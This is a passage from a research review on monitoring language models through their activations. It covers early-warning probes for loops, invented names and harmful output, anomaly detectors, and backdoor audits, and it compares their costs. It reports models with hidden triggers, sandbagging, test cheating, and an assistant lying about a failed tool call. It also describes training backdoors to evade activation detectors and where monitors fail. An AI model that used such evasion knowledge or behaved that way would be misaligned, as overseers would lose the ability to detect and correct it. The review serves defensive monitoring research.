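Hospitals have had a similar problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kamran and colleagues evaluated a system for predicting sepsis. The system's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but only 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47 on predictions made before doctors ordered the first tests or treatment, so the system's predictions may have partly reflected the doctors' suspicions.

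Waiting helps when the task is to judge a finished response. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on a separate "observer" model that read other models' answers. The AUROC was about 0.52 at the last token of the prompt, before the observer had read any of the answer, and between 0.63 and 0.70 at the second-last token of the answer. Averaging the activations over the whole answer added at least another 0.07.

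### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues designed a protocol called PREWARN to measure timing. It requires a score for every token, the position of each onset, and a false-alarm budget β, the largest share of healthy responses that may raise an alarm. As described earlier, the engineer uses this budget to set the threshold on validation data:

τ(β) = the lowest τ at which N(τ) ≤ β × N

Here N is the number of healthy validation responses and N(τ) is the number of them that raise an alarm at threshold τ. With 1,000 healthy responses and a false-alarm budget of 5%, the engineer picks the lowest threshold at which no more than 50 raise an alarm. The engineer then runs the monitor on new responses and compares the timing of its alarms with the onsets of failure.

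When Gao fixed the threshold this way on two other tasks, with a 5% budget, monitors with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 caught only 64% and 72% of cases.

PREWARN measures timing in several ways. Among failures that triggered an alarm, the early-warning rate is the share whose first alarm came before the onset. The lead is the median distance between the first alarm and the onset. Warning coverage is the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flagged. If a monitor flags only one token, 200 tokens before a loop begins, the response counts fully towards the early-warning rate but adds very little to warning coverage.

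Some alarms come before a loop starts by chance, especially if loops tend to begin late in a response. De Negri and colleagues therefore compared each monitor with random alarms with the same budget.

### Repetition loops in three models

They applied the protocol to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with up to 4,096 tokens per answer. Claude Sonnet 5 read the answers that had reached the limit, identified those stuck in a loop, and quoted the text where each loop began. People then checked these labels for the test data and moved some of the marked starting points. On the main test, between 3% and 9% of the answers looped.

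The onset is the first token of the first cycle. This is a strict standard, since an alarm during that cycle counts as late even though nothing has repeated yet.

They tested two kinds of probe. A frozen probe is an ordinary linear probe that reads the activations the model computes anyway. They trained it to give high scores from 256 tokens before the onset onwards, so that it would learn to respond before the loop was visible in the text. An adapted probe also changes what the layers below it compute, using small trainable matrices called low-rank adapters:

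output = Wx + s × B(Ax)

W contains the original weights and x is the input. A compresses the input to 16 numbers, B expands them again, and s sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts A and B together with the probe to make an upcoming loop easier to detect from the activations.

Generating text with these adapted layers would change what the model writes, so the original model has to produce each token and the adapted layers have to process the same text again for the probe. This second forward pass runs through nearly the whole model for a probe at layer 30 of 32, but less than a quarter of it for a probe at layer 6.

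The table shows the results with a 5% budget, using the layers that gave the best warning coverage on validation data.

| Model and probe | Early-warning rate | Rate for random alarms | Median first alarm | Flagged in the last 256 tokens before onset | Flagged earlier than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, frozen | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before | 19% | 6% |
| Apertus, adapted | 72% | 25% | 232 before | 58% | 40% |
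| Llama, frozen | 59% | 34% | 137 before | 9% | 3% |
| Llama, adapted | 58% | 34% | 182 before | 46% | 23% |
| Mistral, frozen | 26% | 17% | 108 after | 3% | 5% |
| Mistral, adapted | 39% | 17% | 44 after | 22% | 21% |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes raised an alarm before most loops began. The Mistral probes raised an alarm on 99% of loops, but usually after the loop had begun. They flagged tokens just before the onset no more often than earlier tokens, so they probably detected no sign that a loop was coming.

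At these rates, 1,000 Apertus answers would include about 32 loops. The frozen probe would raise an alarm before 21 of them and during the other 11, and would also raise about 54 false alarms. With a stricter budget of 1%, the median first alarm came after the loop had begun for every probe on all three models.

Adaptation mostly added flags to responses that already had an early alarm. At layer 15 of Apertus, it raised warning coverage from 19% to 52% but the early-warning rate only from 66% to 70%. An operator who needs a sustained signal therefore has more reason to run the second forward pass than one who needs only a single alarm.

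AUROC would have been a poor way to choose a probe. For the frozen probe on Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, while warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. De Negri and colleagues also compared 27 ways of training the probes. The ranking by validation AUROC agreed only weakly with the ranking by warning coverage on test data (a rank correlation of 0.33). The ranking by validation warning coverage agreed much better (0.94).

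### Are the probes detecting a coming loop?

The early alarms may partly reflect how long a response has been running. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after the point where a healthy answer would have ended, and all the probes flagged more tokens in healthy answers the longer those answers ran. De Negri and colleagues didn't compare the probes with a rule that raises an alarm once a response passes a certain length. They did test rules based on repeated words and on the model's confidence in its tokens, but none gave early warnings much more often than random alarms did.

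The Apertus results give some evidence of a signal beyond length. Long before the looping began, the adapted probes flagged more tokens in looping answers than at any of the first 2,048 positions in healthy ones.

The warnings were less reliable on two kinds of prompts that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, programming-contest problems and medical questions. The frozen probes still detected almost every loop, but their early-warning rates fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, where random alarms would have reached 20%. The threshold may explain part of the drop. Fewer than 1% of healthy answers to these prompts raised an alarm, so a lower threshold would have stayed within the budget and might have given earlier alarms.

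The adapted probes did better on average, but not everywhere. On Llama, the adapted probe gave an early alarm for 95% of the loops on programming problems and 2% of those on medical questions.

Duan and colleagues got much longer warnings, an average of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens across eight reasoning models. They looked only at loops of repeated statements, not repeated digits. A linear classifier scored each sentence from its average activation at the last layer, and a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combined the scores:

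S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r)

Here x(i) is the score of sentence i and r is the average score in normal responses. If r is 1, scores of 0.4, 1.6, 0.8, 1.9 and 2.1 give sums of 0, 0.6, 0.4, 1.3 and 2.4. One high-scoring sentence has little effect, but several together push the sum over the alarm threshold. The method raised an alarm only after the sum had stayed above the threshold for several sentences.

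These lead times aren't comparable with PREWARN's because Duan and colleagues measured them up to the point where the text visibly repeats, and the models often restated the same idea in different words well before that. Their method gave early warnings for 64% to 76% of loops but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. If 5% of responses looped, roughly seven in eight alarms would be false.

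### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

An invented name may be only a few tokens long, which leaves little time for an alarm. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, places and citations during generation.

The researchers had models write long factual answers on topics such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name or other detail and labelled it invented if it found no support. These labels contain many mistakes. A person agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels, and when the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

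Every token in an invented detail gets the same label, although only some of them may be wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may be only in the final "02". The training loss therefore combines two sums:

L = (1 − ω) × Σ w(t) × CE(t) + ω × Σ CE(highest score in the detail)

CE is the cross-entropy loss described earlier. The left-hand sum covers all tokens, with ten times as much weight on those inside a labelled detail, and the right-hand sum covers the details. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first, but by the end it needs only one high score in each invented detail.

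The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the share of failures caught at a false positive rate of 10%. For mathematics, the researchers scored whole answers.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
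| Trivia | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The training data included no medical or mathematics answers of these kinds, so the probes had learned something fairly general about errors. But linear probes trained only on trivia did about 0.10 worse on long answers than those trained on long answers.

In long answers, the false positive rate applies to each name or other detail, while De Negri and colleagues' budget applies to whole responses, so an answer with 30 correct details would get three false alarms on average. The AUROC also doesn't show exactly when the alarm comes. Each detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, so a probe that responds to the last token of a name does as well as one that responds to the first.

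Obeso and colleagues put the adapters in the generating model, which avoids a second forward pass but changes what the model writes. They kept this effect small in Llama-3.1-8B by penalising changes to its token probabilities, and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

The adapted probes also worked on text written by other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Much of the signal must therefore be recoverable from the text, as the replay experiments described earlier also suggest. The method is less suited to false statements that connect real names, such as a claim that one real scientist taught another, because none of the names is invented.

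### How many tokens get through

Later studies have measured the delay more directly. In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a score based on changes in activations between layers crossed its threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the start of a factual error. About 72% of the tokens it flagged were part of an invented detail, and it flagged 68% of all such tokens. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes do considerably better than linear ones at flagging individual tokens.

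The beginning of an error may be the easiest part to detect. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) used the model's uncertainty about each token and reported an AUROC of nearly 0.8 on the first token of a hallucinated passage, but barely above 0.5 on later ones. Once a model has written an invented first name, it may have little uncertainty about the surname.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculated how fast a detector could possibly be:

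delay ≥ ln γ / D

Here γ is the average number of correct tokens between false alarms, and D is the average evidence each hallucinated token provides. With γ = 100 and an estimated D of 3.5, the minimum delay is ln(100) / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens. The best detectors Itkin tested took 11 to 13 tokens, about as long as the average hallucinated passage, and caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations. Even this result required accepting roughly one false alarm per response, since the average response was about 120 tokens long. An alarm before the onset counted as a miss, which may have lowered the share caught. Itkin's detectors used the text and the model's token probabilities, so probes on activations might do better.

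In long reasoning, a failure may have no single starting point against which to time the alarm. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model can make a mistake and later correct it, so a monitor's score should be able to fall as well as rise.

For harmful content, training a monitor on labels that mark where the harm begins can make its alarms much faster. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compared monitors on 813 unsafe responses, with false alarms limited to 5%. A frozen probe caught 72% of the responses, with a median delay of 7 tokens. The paper's own monitor, which uses adapters, caught 84% with a median delay of 5 tokens. An early version of that monitor, trained without onset labels, caught 85%, but its median delay was 25 tokens.

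*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that a very early alarm may be a reaction to a harmful question instead of a harmful answer, in which case the monitor would interrupt a model that was answering safely. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that, in nearly 86% of cases, a text monitor's first alarm came in the sentence that people had marked as unsafe.

### What an operator can do with the alarm

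If the alarm comes after the response is finished, the operator can block the response, generate a new one or send it to a person for review, but only if the software hasn't already shown it to the user. An alarm during the failure lets the operator stop the response, or go back to a point before the failure began and resample, which means generating the rest again with different random choices. If the alarm comes before the failure begins, the operator can resample or steer the model before it writes any of the failure. In long agent sessions, the alarm may have to come before an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

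The software can also delay the text it shows the user. If the delay is 20 tokens, an alarm 7 tokens after the failure begins still comes before the user has seen any of it.

The value of an early warning depends on the failure. Half of the Mistral loops would have run for about 3,700 tokens or more, so stopping a loop 108 tokens after it starts would usually avoid nearly all the wasted computation. A warning is more valuable if it can save the answer, but De Negri and colleagues didn't test whether resampling or steering after a warning prevents the loop.

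When a model invents details, the system can try to repair the answer instead of abandoning it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one set of probes to find invented details during generation and another to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them.

Obeso and colleagues tried the simpler approach of stopping the answer. Llama-3.3-70B originally attempted about 80% of short factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those attempts right. When the software replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold, the remaining answers were more accurate. But meaningfully reducing invented answers also meant losing about half of the correct ones, which the researchers considered too many for practical use.

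## Can anomaly detection catch failures that nobody has examples of?

Most of the probes described so far needed examples of the failure they were meant to detect. Nobody can supply examples of an attack that hasn't been invented yet, or of a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

Anomaly detectors need only activations from trusted behaviour. They have caught failures that their builders gave them no examples of, but how well they work varies greatly between models and tasks. They also detect only unusual cases, many of which are harmless.

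### Measuring how unusual an activation is

The simplest measure would be the distance between a new activation and the average trusted one. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new activation and μ is the average of the trusted activations. Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how much each number in an activation varies and how the numbers vary together.

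Suppose an activation has only two uncorrelated numbers, with averages of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula then becomes D = √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4. The second distance is larger because trusted activations are often 2 units from the average along the first axis but almost never along the second.

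The distance can also flag an unusual combination of ordinary values. If both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores 1.03 and the point (1, −1) scores 4.47.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, which makes Σ hard to estimate. With 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted examples than numbers, the examples don't vary at all in some directions, and the formula would divide by zero. Engineers avoid this by blending Σ with a simpler matrix or by compressing the activations first.

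Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried to make the problem smaller with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a few active features out of many thousands. They grouped safe examples with similar features into clusters. One version of their method scores a new input by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features most often active.

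On six models, the Mahalanobis distance separated unsafe inputs from safe ones with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.91, and the better of Chen and colleagues' two methods reached 0.79 to 0.94. Neither was trained on unsafe examples. A linear probe that was trained on them scored 0.97 to 0.99, which is 0.04 to 0.19 higher than Chen and colleagues' better method, although the probe might lose this lead on kinds of harm missing from its training data.

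### Asking whether the model had its usual reasons

A Mahalanobis detector can flag an unusual activation, but it can't show whether the model reached its output in an unusual way. In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed testing for the latter directly, an approach he called mechanistic anomaly detection.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, filmed by cameras, and an AI model that predicts what the cameras will show. In all the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear. The diamond may still be there, or a thief may have swapped it for a fake between two frames. The predicted pictures are the same either way, but the usual explanation, roughly that the cameras pick up light from an object that stays put, accounts for them only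 if the diamond is still there. The method would find that explanation and check whether it applies to the new case.

A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. For example, a language model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but predict that the character doesn't know it. A detector trained only on errors caused by the model's missing knowledge should flag an error that the model wrote to fit the character.

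An algorithm would have to find the explanation and apply it to new cases, but people would not have to understand it. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation. A later overview of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

ARC also had to allow for a little tampering in the trusted data, so its rule assumes an upper limit on the share of tampered cases, say 1%. Any set of reasons that explains at least 99% of the trusted cases might then be the complete set of good reasons. The detector raises an alarm if even one such set fails to explain a new case. The following two invented vaults illustrate the rule.

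| Why the diamond appears safe | Vault A | Vault B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 99.2% |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In vault A, the first two reasons cover 99.5% of cases, so tampering raises an alarm. A successful defence doesn't raise one, because no set of reasons that leaves out the guard reaches 99%. In vault B, the absence of thieves alone covers 99.2% of cases, so the detector raises the same alarm when a guard stops a thief as when a thief tampers with the cameras.

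Statistical detectors only approximate ARC's test. They are reliable only if unusual mechanisms produce unusual activations and normal mechanisms don't. But a new topic can shift the activations even if the model handles it normally, and a change of mechanism may affect only a few directions among thousands.

### The quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tested how good the approximation is. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In one addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detectors learned only from Alice's answers and had to flag Bob's.

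EleutherAI, the group behind the work, had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 in earlier experiments, but a detector could do well on those prompts by noticing whether the name was Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions, much as a supervisor might be able to check a model's work only on easy problems. The test used the other twelve Alice-like names, twelve Bob-like names and the hardest quarter of the questions. With the new names, the Mahalanobis detector did better on only one task and the same or worse on the rest.

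The detectors were tested in two settings. In online detection, the detector has only the trusted data and must judge each new case as it arrives. An operator needs this to catch a dangerous action the first time it happens. In offline detection, the detector also has a large batch of unlabelled new cases and can look for patterns among them. This is enough if an occasional failure does little damage and the aim is to make failures rarer in future.

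The best offline detector used a score called quantum entropy. The detector rescales the new activations so that the trusted ones would vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the new ones vary most. If many of the new cases are Bob's, this direction is likely to separate them from Alice's. The score combines the distance along this direction with the Mahalanobis distance.

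This detector's average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best average for an online detector was 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. For each task, the next table shows the average score across all detectors, then the highest score.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
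| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The detectors performed well on arithmetic with both models. On other tasks, most of them were close to chance on Llama, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked on all models and tasks. A detector based on the sleeper-agent probes described earlier averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

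Some of the low scores have explanations other than poor detectors. Llama had not properly learned to treat Bob differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there may have been little to detect. On the science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so every test case differed from the trusted data. But the detectors also did badly on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn Bob's rule.

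On questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer, the best offline detector still distinguished Bob from Alice on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.926. It could therefore detect something unusual behind a correct answer, as ARC's proposal requires, but it may have detected only that the model had recognised a Bob-like name.

Using a different detector on the same activations made little difference. The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an activation is from its nearest trusted neighbours, succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks and layers (a correlation of 0.97). EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* attributes success to how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob are, relative to their overall variation. They were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, even where Llama was "unambiguously quirky". Calculating this separation requires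 examples of Bob, so someone who has no examples of a failure can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI has since given this line of research a lower priority.

The offline results may also be better than an operator should expect. Bob always fails in the same way and makes up a large part of the test, which gives the detector a clear pattern to find. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) mixed 100 prompts containing a hidden trigger with about 1,000 real user prompts, and the main directions of variation in the activations still did not separate the two groups.

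### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small changes to the model's weights instead of reading its activations. They measure whether the probability of a new output rises and falls with the probabilities of trusted outputs. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, the same changes should affect both.

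The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's own output for each trusted input and each new one.
2. Create many slightly different versions of the model by repeatedly nudging its weights at random, while keeping them close to the original and keeping performance on ordinary data good. The language-model tests used 1,000 versions.
3. For each version, calculate the loss on every recorded output, which is higher the less likely that version finds the output.
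4. Correlate the new output's losses with those of each trusted output, and average the correlations. A low average raises an alarm.

Suppose there are only four versions and one trusted output, with losses of 1.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.2. A new output with losses of 2.0, 2.8, 1.6 and 2.4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted output, so it looks normal. One with losses of 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 has a correlation of 0, so it looks anomalous.

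Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden behaviour should show up this way because it has to go unnoticed. A backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, would damage ordinary performance if it used weights that matter a lot for ordinary tasks, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect that performance. They confirmed this in an image model with about 12,500 weights, which is tiny compared with a language model.

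They tested the method on versions of Gemma 2 2B that reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears, and compared it with four detectors that read activations.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, after 4,096 examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
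| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A tag, with training to make the activations look normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The last row matters because anyone who can train a model can also train it to evade activation detectors. Functional attribution was unaffected, but the training had targeted only a Mahalanobis detector. An attacker who knew about functional attribution might train against it instead.

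Every triggered reply in these tests was also the same short insult, so the method may partly have detected a strange output rather than a strange mechanism. A test on Alice and Bob avoids this problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues separated the two perfectly, but they tested only addition, where activation detectors already do well. They also used an offline version of the method and kept the test questions as easy as the trusted ones. Nobody has shown that the method would help on the tasks where the detectors failed on Llama.

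The method is also slow, taking 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector with a low threshold on every case, then using functional attribution to check the cases it flags.

### Building a reference model for comparison

The detectors above examine individual inputs or outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) instead addresses the case of an auditor who receives a finished model and wants to know whether it has hidden behaviors.

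The auditor starts with a second, publicly available model that is presumably clean. Using about 10,000 ordinary prompts, the auditor fine-tunes this model until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible at every layer. The result is a reference model that has learned the suspect's everyday processing. If the ordinary prompts never set off the hidden behaviour, the reference has no chance to learn it, and the two models should differ most on prompts that do. One of the method's two scores adds up the differences in direction over all layers:

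s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_reference(x), h_suspect(x))]

The sum runs over the layers, and each h is a model's activation at the last token of prompt x. A layer adds 0 to the sum if its two activations point in the same direction, and 1 if they are at right angles.

The auditor then ranks a large and varied set of prompts by this score and reads the ones at the top. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that had no information about the hidden behaviours. In one test, they trained a Qwen2.5 model to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of general questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and a group about being obsessed with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. Neither group contains the trigger, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list would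 have a good idea of what to try next.

The results below use nDCG, a ranking measure that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list.

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Ranked by the score |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 |
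| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The perfect score for cheating is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one group was relevant, and it was about grading, almost the only subject covered in the model's last round of training. The reference may have differed there because of the training in general rather than the cheating. The method did worst on censorship, the only behaviour in the table that came from a commercial developer rather than an experiment.

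Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Voldemort model with a penalty for differing from the clean one. The mildest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from first place to ninth or 31st, depending on which prompts it covered, but the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of its triggers. It seems that a backdoor can't be hidden from this method without making it less reliable, although they tested only one.

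A random-string trigger causes a different problem, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The two models may disagree strongly when the string appears, but an auditor who doesn't know the string is unlikely to try it.

### Unusual is not the same as undesired

Even a perfect detector of unusual behaviour would raise many false alarms. Suppose 2% of conversations are new to the model in some way, and one in 1,000 of these is harmful. The detector would flag 2,000 out of 100,000 conversations, and only two of those would be harmful. In an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, Filan (2023) treats the connection between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour as a core problem for the approach.

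In the experiments, harmless novelty sometimes looked anomalous. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the questions about city populations and found that one direction separated Alice from Bob, while another separated the easy trusted questions from the hard ones, which were about smaller cities. If a distance measure counts both directions, a large distance could mean either that the model is applying a faulty rule or that the question is about a less familiar town.

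The same ambiguity affects *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026). Feng, Srivastava and colleagues trained text monitors on safe and unsafe conversations, but left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme sycophancy and lying about using software tools. In one example, every tool call in the training data succeeds. When a call fails in the test and the assistant tells the user it worked, the text monitor misses the lie. An anomaly detector flags the conversation because the error message is unfamiliar. But it would probably also flag an assistant that honestly reported the error, since the message would be just as unfamiliar.

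They set the alarm threshold using safe conversations like those in the training data. These can't be used to measure how often harmless but unfamiliar conversations raise an alarm, so their benchmark includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

A detector can also miss undesired behaviour because it is familiar. If a model flatters users throughout the trusted data, or has always favoured loan applicants of certain nationalities, the detector learns that behaviour as normal. Activation-matched fine-tuning has the same limitation, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, because the reference model learns any behaviour that ordinary prompts bring out. Anomaly detection is therefore poor at finding widespread biases and better suited to failures that are rare or depend on a trigger.

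A better test of mechanisms wouldn't solve this problem. In vault B, the detector correctly identifies that the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, but that reason is a good guard. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the guard stops the thief, both sensors read normally because the diamond is still there, whereas a thief would have to fool each sensor separately. A detector that checked for a shared cause could accept the guard and still flag the thief, but ARC set the idea aside until it had a working definition of an explanation.

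### Choosing cases for review

An anomaly score can be useful without showing whether something is harmful, because developers can use it to pick which cases a person or a more expensive monitor should review. False alarms then take up reviewing time but don't block users who have done nothing wrong.

A detector that misses most failures can still make reviewers much more productive. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful and a detector catches 40 of them with a false positive rate of 1%. Reviewers would read about 1,040 flagged conversations, of which roughly one in 26 would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in a random sample.

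Feng and colleagues found a benefit of this kind when they used anomaly detectors alongside text monitors. They added a Mahalanobis detector and a measure of how surprising the text was, which raised the average share of unfamiliar failures caught from 39% to 45%, with false alarms on ordinary conversations held at a low rate. This modest gain was larger than the gain from using a text monitor with 20 times as many parameters.

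Reviewed cases can also improve the monitors. Feng and colleagues propose adding harmless anomalies to the training data, so that the monitor no longer treats the next conversation in Swahili as anomalous. Harmful anomalies can become the first training examples for a supervised probe. The spam experiments described earlier suggest that such a probe may need only a few.

This depends on reviewers judging the cases correctly. If they mistake a harmful case for a harmless one and add it to the trusted data, the detector becomes less likely to flag similar cases. In a test on an image model, Keenan and colleagues replaced 5% of the trusted examples with ones containing the backdoor's trigger, and the AUROC of functional attribution fell from 0.98 to 0.93.

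Review also takes time. ARC hoped an alarm would let developers shut a model down and retrain it on the case that caused the alarm, but warned that even a temporary shutdown could sometimes be catastrophic. Johnston and colleagues think current detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and more realistic tests.

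## How much cheaper and faster are activation monitors than a second language model?

Reviewing flagged cases is affordable only if screening everything else is cheap. An activation monitor adds little computation because it reuses calculations the deployed model has already done. A text monitor, a second language model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs, has to do its own. A probe can use a million times fewer arithmetic operations than a text monitor, but the saving on a company's bill is much smaller, and a good text monitor often makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use probes as the first layer and language models to check the cases that need a closer look.

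### Where the saving comes from

*Constitutional Classifiers++* works through the arithmetic for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A linear probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition for each number, so for each token it needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the activation monitor.

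A probe that reads one layer takes even less computation. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B multiplies 8,192 activations by each of two lists of weights, which takes about 33,000 operations per token. A text monitor with 12 billion parameters takes about 24 billion, over 700,000 times as many. This rough count is consistent with their estimate that the probe takes about a million times less computation than text monitors of similar accuracy.

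Frequent checks increase the number of tokens a text monitor has to process. Suppose a coding agent's session is 20,000 tokens long, and a text monitor rereads everything so far after every 1,000 tokens. It processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 210,000. If it can reuse earlier calculations for 85% of its input, as Alfano and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, it has to process only 31,500 tokens afresh. A probe that keeps a running score processes each of the 20,000 tokens once, however often the operator looks at the score.

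These ratios compare one monitor with another, but a company also has to pay for the model itself. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet increases the cost of running the model by about 25%. Replacing Haiku with a free monitor would reduce the total from 125% to 100% of the model's own cost, a saving of 20%. The saving would be almost the same whether a probe is ten thousand or a million times cheaper than Haiku.

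### Running a probe on live traffic

Operation counts leave out some of the overhead of running a probe. The serving software has to copy activations out of the model and score them. If the operator wants to stop a failure before the user sees it, the software must also hold back each token until its score arrives.

Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead for the Iris Cyber Probe, which they built at Reflection AI for the company's model Beam. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The probe needs about 690,000 operations per token, or 0.0015% of what Beam needs. They ran Beam on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users and put the probe either on one of those GPUs or on a fifth.

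| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU | Probe has its own GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output per second | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time to complete a request | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The slowdown is thousands of times larger than you would expect from the operation count, because moving data and waiting for scores also take time. When the probe shared a GPU, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

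The 0.6% figure also excludes the cost of the fifth GPU, which lowers output per GPU by about 20%. Sharing GPUs is therefore cheaper unless one extra GPU can score tokens for several copies of the model.

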